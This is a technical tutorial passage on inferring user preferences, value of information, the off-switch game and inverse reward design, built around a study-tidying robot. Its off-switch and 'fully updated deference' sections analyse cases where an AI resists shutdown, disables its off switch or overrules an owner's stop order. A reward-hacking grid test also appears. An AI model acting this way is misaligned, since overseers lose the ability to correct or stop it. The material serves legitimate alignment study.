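| Examples from the user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% |
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 88.2% |
| 5 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 97.2% |

Accuracy starts at 75% because the groups disagree about half of all pairs, and a model that doesn't know the user's group can only guess on those. On UltraFeedback, using only pairs on which a user who values helpfulness and a user who values honesty disagree, the method did almost as well with ten examples as reward models trained on one type of user alone.

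Ordinary data contains fewer disagreements, since a helpful reply is often honest as well. Kobalczyk and colleagues worked out what this costs. Let half the users choose by helpfulness and half by honesty, let both scores follow a bell curve, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between them. After one comparison, the best possible guess about the user's type is wrong with probability

error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

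A comparison reveals the user's type only if the types disagree about the pair. Otherwise the type must be guessed with even odds, so the probability of error is half the probability that the types agree. At ρ = −1 the types always disagree and the error is 0. At ρ = 0.7 they disagree about one pair in four and the error is 37%. Eight random comparisons would then still have a 10% chance of including no pair on which the types disagree, whereas one well-chosen comparison would identify the type.

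### Choosing from a set

A different approach is to prepare several complete reward functions or policies and pick one for each user. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, build such a set without knowing how many groups of users there are or who belongs to which. They start with a pool of random candidates and shuffle everyone's comparisons. They then go through the comparisons in order, keeping only the candidates that rank each pair as the person did and skipping any comparison that no remaining candidate matches. The survivor enters a new pool. They reshuffle and repeat until the new pool is full, make small random changes to its members, and start again with that pool.

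The shuffling protects minority preferences. Among the owners of studies, about four shuffles in ten put a vote for sparing the desk ahead of any vote for clearing it, so D's reward function stays in the pool. The Bayesian sampler that Brown and colleagues ran on a laptop lacks this protection because it infers a single reward function from all the choices. In a test with two groups, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that the sampler's posterior suited only one group, while their pool contained a good reward function for each.

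The method's guarantee assumes noiseless choices. With real people, a careless click can come first in the shuffle and eliminate good candidates. The evidence for chat is also indirect, because the method was tested by averaging the whole set, not by picking a member for each user. On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, this averaging reduced the rate of harmful failures from 25.1% to 17.6% but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points.

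### Examples in the prompt

Language models can also infer a user's preferences without z. In this approach, called in-context inference, the developer puts the user's past choices into the prompt, and the model infers the preferences as it processes them. The prompt keeps details that a short vector would lose, but this approach provides no explicit probabilities, and it is harder to tell what the model has inferred.

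Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained a small language model for this purpose. In each round they picked a synthetic user, put a few of that user's choices in the prompt, and trained the model to favour the reply the user preferred on a different question. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then answers with that description in its prompt. They tested the model on 1,500 synthetic users and questions of every kind, using a language model as the judge. The win rates below compare the trained model with the same model before this training.

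| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no special training | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 67.3% |
| Ordinary preference training | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| True description of the user in the prompt | 90.9% |

The written description provides almost everything that the true one does. *P-GenRM* (2026) also describes preferences in words, as a persona and a scoring guide that change with the situation. A user could read and correct such a text, which isn't possible with a vector.

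But a model may use the examples in its prompt without learning what the user likes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, gave reward models of this type the swap test. They reversed the labels on a user's past choices, and 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples, which had raised accuracy on one training set from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues think the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics a user had asked about. Even a perfect model would keep some of its predictions after the swap. If nobody in the population likes false answers, for example, it would treat a label favouring one as a mistake, though it is hard to explain a figure as high as 86% this way.

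Their alternative is to write each choice into a small part of the model's weights, W:

W ← W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size. Roughly, new replies score higher the more they resemble the chosen reply and the less they resemble the rejected one. Swapping the labels exactly reverses the update, so it must depend on which reply was chosen. This approach improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

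In robotics, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) had already adapted a reward model's weights to a few comparisons. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, they trained the model on ten earlier tasks, and it then learned new tasks from a twentieth of the usual number of comparisons. They used ordinary gradient steps for each new task, whereas Wang and colleagues update the weights in a single pass through the model.

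Measuring how far a model's inferences are from ideal requires a task with a known right answer. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) again uses flights, described by four features, and compares language models with an exact Bayesian assistant that updates after each flight the user picks. It also compares two training signals. One comes from an oracle that recommends the user's favorite flight even in the first round, when no assistant could know it. The other comes from the Bayesian assistant, which recommends its best guess from the evidence so far and is sometimes wrong. The second signal seems better for training an assistant that starts without knowing the user's preferences.

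### Real people

Singh and colleagues also tested their model on 50 people, who first made some choices and then judged replies to 11 new questions. Participants preferred the personalised reply to the original model's reply 68% of the time, and to the reply from a model fine-tuned on similar data 72% of the time. This is one of the few tests with real users, and both results are clearly better than chance.

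It is less clear how much of this result comes from personalisation. Among synthetic users, ordinary preference training won 72% of the time without any information about the individual, and the human study didn't include that model. *APM* (2026) finds a related weakness in automated judges, whose ratings conflate good writing with a good match to the user. It therefore assigns preferences by arbitrary mappings that a model can infer only from the user's history. A simple check with real people would be to show them replies personalised for somebody else.

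The drop from synthetic to real users isn't surprising, because Singh and colleagues made the synthetic users more consistent than most people are. Whenever a persona was too vague to decide between two replies, a language model picked one and added a reason to the persona. This reduced the average uncertainty in the personas' choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly the difference between giving the same answer two times in three and 97 times in 100. Training on these personas teaches the assistant to expect a very high β in the human model, so it may read too much into a real user's passing whim.

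### Preferences in passing

Most users will never label pairs of replies, so an assistant must learn mainly from ordinary conversation. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) separates three levels of difficulty. A user with hay fever may say so outright, or may ask for help with an email that mentions sneezing and a meeting in a tea house instead of the park. In the hardest case, the user only talks about watery eyes on windy spring days and asks for tablets that don't cause drowsiness. The test separately measures whether the model can identify the preference and whether it acts on it, since a model could answer a direct question about hay fever and still suggest a picnic in a meadow.

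Preferences that users only imply seem to be recoverable. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), people read users' conversations and answered 200 questions about such preferences with high accuracy.

Models can also apply a user's preferences too widely. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) tested models that store preferences in memory and then write to third parties on the user's behalf. Someone who enjoys jokes in a chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office. The models that followed preferences most closely also misapplied them most often, and neither stronger reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem. A single number for "likes jokes" can't express this kind of preference, because the reward has to depend on the situation as well as the reply.

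### Asking the user

A conversational assistant can ask users about their preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests whether models can uncover a simulated user's hidden preference through conversation and then use it. The models generally could, but their success varied a lot with the task and topic, and the paper calls for methods that need fewer turns. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge, and as a user it may be more forthcoming than a real person in a hurry.

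A model can save turns by asking questions that users are likely to answer differently. Variational preference learning picks the comparisons with the largest expected information gain about z. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of comparisons needed, though Poddar and colleagues didn't try it on language models. But a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so telling 1,500 users apart takes at least 11 answers. An open question such as "Is there anything I should leave alone?" can get more information from D in one turn, if D thinks to mention the desk. Whether a question is worth the interruption also depends on what the assistant could get wrong without it.

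### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

All these systems infer which replies people prefer, but people can prefer replies that don't serve them. If a student always chooses the finished solution over a hint, a perfect encoder would infer a preference for finished solutions, and the assistant would keep supplying them even if hints would help the student learn more. Better inference makes this worse, because θ describes which replies the student prefers rather than which ones help. Singh and colleagues warn that personalisation could create echo chambers, and they left questions about values out of their experiments. Proposals to train chat assistants through assistance games target the user's underlying goal instead, but that goal is harder to observe than a choice between replies.

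The users in the training data also limit what the assistant can infer. A model trained on one user who wants helpfulness and another who wants honesty has no z for someone who mainly wants brevity, so it will assign that person the closer of those two types. In Singh and colleagues' review-writing test, the win rate with eight examples was 80% for the kinds of user seen in training and 74% for users who combined their traits in new ways. Larger synthetic populations only partly help. The 1,500 personas started from age, location and gender, and a language model filled in the rest, so they reflect how that model describes people.

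## Choosing actions while the preference is uncertain

Once the robot has a posterior, it still needs a rule for choosing an action. Several rules are possible, and at the original prior (0.6 for T, 0.4 for D) the best and worst differ by about 10 points of reward.

| Rule | What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest candidate's policy | Tidies all | −2 |
| Draw a candidate from the posterior and follow its policy | Tidies all 60% of the time | 1.52 |
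| Take the action with the highest expected reward | Spares the desk | 6.8 |
| Ask at a cost of 1, then act on the answer | Tidies all for T, spares the desk for D | 8.2 |

Following the most likely candidate does badly because the agent chooses T whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, and ignores how much D stands to lose. Drawing a candidate at random has a milder form of the same flaw. Random draws make sense for an agent that repeats a task many times and learns from the results, since it occasionally tries each possibility, but here a single trial is enough to ruin the order of D's papers.

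Maximising expected reward does take the stakes into account. Under this rule the robot clears the desk only if T is more than seven times as likely as D, because clearing it wrongly costs 28 and sparing it wrongly costs 4. (A policy trained on a shared encoding makes the same choice, since it is best for the mean reward. Planning for the worst candidate, a more cautious rule used with inverse reward design, would spare the desk as long as D is possible at all.)

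*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* compares the expected-value rule with one that mixes the policies for each goal in proportion to their probabilities. Mixing was less accurate and produced longer plans on average, but it better matched people's graded judgements about how to help. In one case where the system had put more probability on the wrong gem, the expected-value rule confidently took the wrong actions, while mixing sometimes succeeded.

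### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the current probability of T. The expected rewards are then:

- tidy all: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- spare the desk: 6p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 2p
- ask, then act: 10p + 8(1 − p) − 1 = 7 + 2p

Asking is best when p is between 0.25 and about 0.96. Below that range the robot should spare the desk without asking, and above it the robot should clear the desk without asking. If the owner skips the desk while tidying, p falls, and after two skips a question is no longer worth it:

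| Observed so far | Probability of T | Best action without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| One skip | 0.314 | 7.37 | 7.63 |
| Two skips | 0.123 | 7.75 | 7.25 |

The general calculation is the value of information, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(beliefs after that answer) − V(current beliefs)

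V is the expected reward of the best available action under the given beliefs. The assistant asks the question with the highest value minus cost, and acts if this difference is not positive for any question. For the robot's prior, the value is 9.2 − 6.8 = 2.4, which is also the average regret of sparing the desk. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) points out that the value of perfect information always equals the expected regret of the best available action, and uses this to explain why uncertainty should prompt people to ask mainly when a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

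A robot that asks whenever its uncertainty exceeds some threshold can't reproduce these decisions. Its entropy is 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.54 bits at p = 0.123, yet it should ask at 0.9, because it would otherwise clear the desk and risk losing 28. At 0.123 it would spare the desk and risk losing only 4. Asking whether D is protecting unfinished work or ornaments could yield a full bit of information, but the answer is worth nothing here because the robot would spare the desk either way.

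All this assumes that the owner answers reliably. If the owner's answers are only as reliable as their tidying was, the question that reduced entropy by 0.28 bits is worth 0.42 points of reward, so the robot shouldn't give up 1 point to ask it. If the owner is equally likely to misspeak under T and D, the answer has to be right about 90% of the time for the question to be worth 1 point.

### Why switching policies never produces a question

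T's policy never asks, because an agent that knows it is serving T would get 10 by tidying and only 9 by asking. D's policy never asks either, since asking would lower its reward from 8 to 7. Any rule that only chooses between these policies will therefore never ask, however uncertain the robot is. Training on more candidates doesn't help, because each round of training gives the policy the reward to maximise, so it has nothing to learn by asking.

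Averaging the candidates' long-run values, as Fern and colleagues' assistant did, has a different problem. Those values assume that the agent will know the preference from the next step on. Free waiting therefore scores 9.2, more than asking (8.2) or sparing the desk (6.8). If the owner does nothing informative, the robot could wait indefinitely without learning the preference.

Designers can add a separate calculation of the value of asking, or train an agent that doesn't receive the true preference as an input. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes the training route for chat assistants. It uses information omitted from a request to train and evaluate the assistant, but hides that information from the assistant itself, so the assistant has a reason to ask. It also lets users choose how much effort to spend on answering. (Solving the full game,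 in which the person may also choose to teach, is the aim of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

### Questions and corrections in language models

Dong and colleagues tested the separate value calculation with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had to guess an animal, diagnose an illness from a chat with a patient, choose a flight and shop online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. Other methods asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Even when the researchers tuned these methods by hand for each task, the value calculation matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question.

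*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write several hypotheses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then simulates the answers to possible questions under each hypothesis. In a simulated kitchen, where the cook might want non-dairy milk or drinks served first, this method satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked also did about six points worse than the value-of-information method, so asking more questions doesn't guarantee a better result.

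More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased its reasoning effort, it asked fewer questions, and its gains in accuracy were limited and uneven. They suggest that the model used the extra effort to compose its answer.

They also studied users who can correct the assistant after it acts. With these users, their method asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the total rose for every other method they compared. The study robot can also benefit from corrections. Suppose it tidies everything except the desk and then lets the owner correct it, which lowers the owner's reward by 1. T corrects it and ends up with 9, while D says nothing and gets 8, for an average of 8.6. This is higher than the 8.2 from asking because only T has to make an effort. The robot must leave the desk alone at first,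 because once it has cleared the desk, a correction from D comes too late.

These results come from simulated users. Both methods evaluate only the next question, so they could miss one that is useless alone but valuable with a follow-up.

### Acting now and learning later

The assistant may have to start acting before anyone can answer questions about the preference. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) analyses this case as a delayed-specification assistance game. The designers draw θ from the prior, and the person reveals the whole reward function to the assistant at a random time t. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about θ, and its actions don't affect t. The assistant tries to maximise its expected discounted reward over the whole period, averaged over θ and t.

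After the revelation, the assistant should simply follow the best policy for θ. Before it, the assistant's behaviour can't depend on θ, so only the mean reward matters. The objective therefore splits in two:

E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ], with the sum running from i = 0 to t − 1

R̄ is the mean reward across the candidates. V̄(s) is the average, across the candidates, of the best return the assistant could get from state s if it knew which candidate was correct. So the assistant should collect mean reward while it waits, and be in a state from which it can do well under many candidates when the person speaks. If the person will never speak, the second term vanishes and the assistant can do no better than maximise the mean reward.

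Problems with hidden information are usually very hard to solve exactly. But if the person has the same chance q of speaking at every step, Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant can treat this as an ordinary decision problem with a modified reward and discount factor:

R′(s) = (1 − q) R̄(s) + q V̄(s), discounted by (1 − q)γ

A reward-conditioned agent's value estimates could supply V̄.

If the probability of T is 0.9, a robot that expects no further information clears the desk, because clearing it averages 7 and sparing it averages 6.2. Now suppose there is a chance q that the owner will come home and state a preference while the robot can still clear the desk. If the robot has spared the desk, it can then get 10 if the preference is T or 8 if it is D, which averages 9.8. If it has cleared the desk, it still gets 7 on average. Sparing the desk is therefore better when 6.2(1 − q)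 + 9.8q exceeds 7, which happens when q is above about 0.22, even though the robot is 90% sure the papers should go.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea on two small grids. In one, an agent could reach its goal quickly by permanently pushing a crate into a corner, and in the other it could bump into a person. They compared an agent trained only to reach the goal with one trained by attainable utility preservation, and revealed the true reward at step 10. When they used 1,000 random reward functions as the truth, the preserving agent did better on 78% of them in the crate world but only 49% in the other, and they didn't know why the second result was weaker. Its advantage was large when the true reward penalised the side effect, but researchers had designed the method for those cases. It also lost very little when they reversed that reward to favour the side effect, which is more telling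 because the agent did so by keeping both possibilities open.

Keeping options open is safe in this model partly because the person always gets to speak. A real assistant could preserve its ability to act by making itself hard to correct, and Turner and colleagues warn that maximising this ability may be a bad idea when the agent shares the world with people.

### Increasing the person's influence

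Another approach is to preserve the person's options. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions affect what happens later. The assistant needs no candidate preferences and no posterior. At each step, empowerment is the mutual information between the person's action a and a future state s⁺:

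I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[ log( P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ) ]

If boxes block the study door, the owner stays in the hall whatever they do, so their actions carry no information about where they will be. Once the robot has moved the boxes, an owner who is equally likely to head for the desk or the bookcase has one bit of influence. The robot maximises the discounted sum of this influence over time. It learns to make two predictions of future states, one with the owner's action and one without, and receives a reward for the difference between them.

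Myers and colleagues prove that, over long enough horizons, high empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, can eventually reach every state, and has a reward function drawn uniformly from a very broad set. The guarantee therefore depends on a prior even though the assistant doesn't use one, and that prior, like white noise, is a poor description of what people want.

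They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a two-player cooking game, where the partner was a network trained to imitate human players. The scores below are game rewards.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

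The new method clearly did best in all three kitchens. But this isn't strong evidence against inferring rewards, because the version of reward inference tested there never did much better than random actions, and in Cramped Room it did far worse than random. In a grid where the assistant moves blocks out of a person's way, the new method and the earlier one did about equally well with two blocks, and the new one did better with more. Neither experiment involved real people.

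Influence can also conflict with what a person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child, which is no reason for an assistant to discourage them from having one. A similar problem arises in the study, where an empty desk may let the owner do more things but D would still rather have the papers. The method looks most useful for clearing obstacles when the assistant knows very little about the person. It discards information that would matter once the assistant knows more.

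### The off-switch game

A person can also influence an assistant by stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an assistant has reason to allow this. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows U while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts this as a game in which Nature first draws U at random.) The robot has three choices:

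- *Act* without letting the person intervene, which yields U.
- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Propose the action and wait.* The person then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[P(person allows it | U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting then gives the robot all the possible gains and none of the losses, so Δ is never negative. It is positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as for asking a question, with the person's decision as the answer.

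Suppose the robot has tidied the rest of the study and is considering the desk. Clearing it adds 4 under T and subtracts 28 under D, so if the owner is rational, Δ is the smaller of 4p and 28(1 − p). The last column below is for an owner who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Probability of T | Δ, owner never wrong | Δ, owner wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.04 |
| 0.875 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
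| 0.99 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.028 | −0.37 |

With the fallible owner, the robot does better to clear the desk without giving them a say once p passes 0.984. This isn't always undesirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

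Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(person overrules the robot)

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions track U closely.

A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies earns less reward, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot served people best when its uncertainty matched the true posterior, which narrows as it learns.

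### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this last point into an objection. In its example, an AI gives three utility functions equal probability and starts to maximise the first. When its programmers try to shut it down, it infers that the second or third must be right. If a compromise between those two would score 4 whichever is right, and people left to themselves would score 7, the AI should accept shutdown rather than pursue the compromise. But if it could score 10 by avoiding shutdown, learning everything it can about which function is right, and then maximising that one, that would be the best choice. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

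Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn, and then decide. This holds for the study at p = 0.6. Waiting for the owner who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 1.04, while disabling the switch and learning the preference perfectly by watching would be worth 2.4.

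A reply on an AI alignment forum argues that this isn't a strong objection to uncertainty about utility. If one of the AI's candidate utility functions is the true one, the AI resists shutdown because it expects to serve people better by continuing. People are better off if it is right, and more capable systems should be wrong less often. On this view, the danger in Arbital's example is that none of the three candidates is the true utility function, which is a problem with the prior.

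The reply holds up when the robot's model is correct. Suppose p is 0.99 and the fallible owner tells the robot to stop. The probability of T falls to 11/12, but clearing the desk is still worth 1.33 on average, so the robot clears it anyway. This is the wrong choice for one in twelve of the owners who protest, but in this case overruling protests serves owners better on average than obeying them.

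The earlier owner wants the piles of books left alone, but the robot considers only T and D. Shelving the books is worth 6 under T and 8 under D, so the robot assigns zero probability to its being harmful. Δ is therefore zero even with a perfectly rational owner, and negative if the owner might ever stop the robot by mistake. The owner's protest doesn't change the robot's decision, because the owner would have no reason to object under either T or D. This is true at the original prior of 0.6 and 0.4, before the robot has learned anything. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) has a more extreme version, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is uncertain only about which colour people would like.

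So the forum reply seems right that the problem originates in a missing candidate, not in the posterior sharpening. But that doesn't make the off switch a reliable safeguard. People want one mainly in case the designers have left something out, and in that case the robot's uncertainty gives it no reason to keep the switch working. Making the robot more capable doesn't help, since it already reasons correctly from its prior. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves a related result about a robot that follows orders. If the robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely, however much it observes.

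A broader prior helps somewhat. If the designers give 1% to owners who would lose 50 when their books move, Δ for shelving the books rises from 0 to 0.5 with a rational owner. But this again depends on the designers thinking of the books. It seems safer to build an off switch that works whether or not the robot has an incentive to preserve it. This is easy for a machine that tidies a study, but much harder for a system capable enough to find a way around the switch.

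## Inverse reward design

Designers who write a reward function by hand can leave something out of it, just as they can leave a candidate out of a prior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She rewards the robot for arriving quickly and penalises it for driving on grass. There is no lava where she tests it, so she doesn't think to penalise lava, and the robot later drives straight into some.

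Inverse reward design addresses this problem by treating the reward Alice wrote, the proxy reward, as evidence about the reward she intended. She presumably wrote something that worked where she tried it. A reward function with a penalty for lava would have produced the same driving there, so her choice of proxy gives no reason to think that lava is harmless. The robot should therefore be fairly sure about grass and unsure about lava. Like the three-step scheme, the method uses a prior and a posterior over reward functions, but its evidence is a written reward instead of a person's actions.

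We interpret each other's sentences in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The meaning of what Alice wrote also depends on what she could have written instead.

### The designer model

Let w\* be the weights Alice intends, w̃ the weights she writes, and M̃ the training environment she has in mind. A trajectory ξ (xi) is the sequence of states the robot passes through, and φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along it. The model of the designer is

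P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

The average is over the trajectories the robot would follow in M̃ if it optimised w̃. This is the Boltzmann-rational human model again, except that the person is choosing a reward function instead of an action. The better a proxy makes the robot behave in training, judged by Alice's true weights, the more likely she is to write it. With Bayes' rule, the posterior is

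P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature total when the robot optimises w̃ in M̃. The normaliser Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written.

Suppose the owner of the study can write either T's reward function or D's, and writes T's. If the desk was empty when the owner tested the function, both functions would have made the robot do the same thing. An owner with preference T and one with preference D were then equally likely to write T's function, so the choice is no evidence and the probability of T stays at 0.6. If there were papers on the desk, an owner with preference D would have watched the robot clear them, a loss of 28, and would almost certainly have rewritten the reward. The choice is then strong evidence for T, whose probability rises to nearly 1 with β = 1 and to 0.94 even with β = 0.1.

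Inverse reward design has the drawback of treating a deliberate zero the same as a forgotten one. If Alice knows that her robot is heatproof and leaves lava out of the reward function on purpose, the robot will still be unsure about lava.

### Why the posterior is hard to compute

Samplers can usually ignore the final division in Bayes' rule, because the divisor is the same for every candidate. But Z̃(w) depends on w, so it doesn't cancel. It is also a sum over every possible proxy, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find how the robot would behave. With 20 features and ten possible weights for each, there are 10²⁰ proxies. Statisticians call a posterior like this doubly intractable.

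Without the normaliser Z̃(w), a candidate that adds 100 points to every trajectory would look like an excellent explanation of any proxy Alice wrote. The normaliser removes this advantage because the extra 100 points also raise the score of every other proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies instead of all of them. The robot plans once for each sampled proxy, stores the feature totals, and reuses them for every candidate w. They found it helped to include the best behaviour for w itself in the sum.

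The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in Alice's training environment if it optimised her proxy. It then infers the weights as if it had observed β expert demonstrations of that behaviour. The more the designers trust Alice to write good rewards, the larger β is.

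### Planning for the worst case

Suppose the true weight of lava is either 0 or −4, with equal prior probability, and Alice's training map had no lava. The lava weight doesn't affect the reward of any trajectory on that map, so her proxy is equally likely under both weights and the posterior probability of each stays at one half. The robot then reaches a shortcut that saves 3 points but crosses one cell of lava.

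| Route | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight −4 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Long way round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut, even though its inference was perfect. The posterior only keeps it from being sure that lava is harmless. To keep it out of the lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues change the planner:

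best trajectory = argmax over ξ of (min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ))

The robot samples a set of weight vectors from the posterior, scores each trajectory by the lowest reward any of them gives it, and picks the trajectory with the highest score, which here is the longer route.

"Worst case" means the worst weight in the sample, so the sample size affects how cautious the robot is. If lava is harmful with probability 0.01, a sample of 10 weights has a 90% chance of containing none under which lava is harmful, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance.

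The worst-case rule also depends on which behaviour we assign a reward of 0. Adding a constant to all the rewards under one candidate never affects an expected-reward planner's choice, but it can reverse a worst-case planner's. The table gives the long way round a reward of 0 under both weights. If we assign 0 to the short cut instead, the long way scores −3 if lava is harmless and +1 if it is harmful. Its worst case is now −3, which is lower than the short cut's 0, so the robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, including the robot's starting state, which encourages it to stay put when it is unsure. The average behaviour in training worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training map for the robot to behave much as it had there.

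They also had to decide whether to take the minimum once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose one sampled candidate penalises only lava, by 4, and another penalises only swamp, by 4. A path through one cell of each has a worst case of −4 if the same candidate applies throughout, and −8 if the worst candidate can change at each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, but it was much more robust in their tests, since a small sample may not contain any single candidate that penalises every danger correctly.

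Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If a strange new cell is worth 10 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, it is worth 9.45 on average, but the robot will go around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, with a giant pot of gold as their example, and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key. A better prior would also help. If data from other people put the probability that lava is harmful at 0.95, the short cut would be worth −0.8 on average, and the robot would avoid it without worst-case planning.

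### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. There were four conditions:

- *Side effects.* The robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, but there is no lava in training.
- *Reward hacking.* Two sensors each report the terrain and always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
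- *Raw observations.* The robot has no feature for lava. It sees 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The proxy is a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains.
- *Classifier.* The robot sees the same 50 numbers, but a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy rewards the labels.

In the first two conditions, the researchers drew the proxy at random. In the other two, the proxy assigned a reward of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. They compared robots that used worst-case planning with each approximation of the posterior to a robot that took the proxy literally, and counted the share of runs in which each robot touched lava.

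The cautious robots reliably avoided the lava in the first two conditions. In the sensor test, a proxy that relies on either sensor explains the training behaviour equally well, so the robot heads for a target that both sensors recognise. The results were similar with raw observations, which is more impressive because neither Alice nor the robot had any concept of lava. The classifier condition was much harder for every method because a map has many lava cells, and the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as a target.

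The robot became cautious in these tests, but the results don't show that it remained useful, because a robot that never moved would also have touched no lava. Every new terrain was dangerous, which favours caution. The tests also didn't use rewards written by human designers.

### A separate reward for each environment

People did write the rewards in a follow-up by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designers usually tune one reward until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let them write a separate reward for each environment and then combine the evidence:

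P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × ∏ᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

An owner could write one reward for the study and another for the kitchen. The kitchen reward might put a silly weight on loose papers, but the kitchen has no papers, so that weight doesn't affect the posterior.

In two studies, 30 people set rewards for a grid world and 60 people set rewards for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. They adjusted sliders until the robot's path matched one on the screen. Averaged over the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one for all environments, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments. People also rated writing separate rewards 84.6% higher for ease of use.

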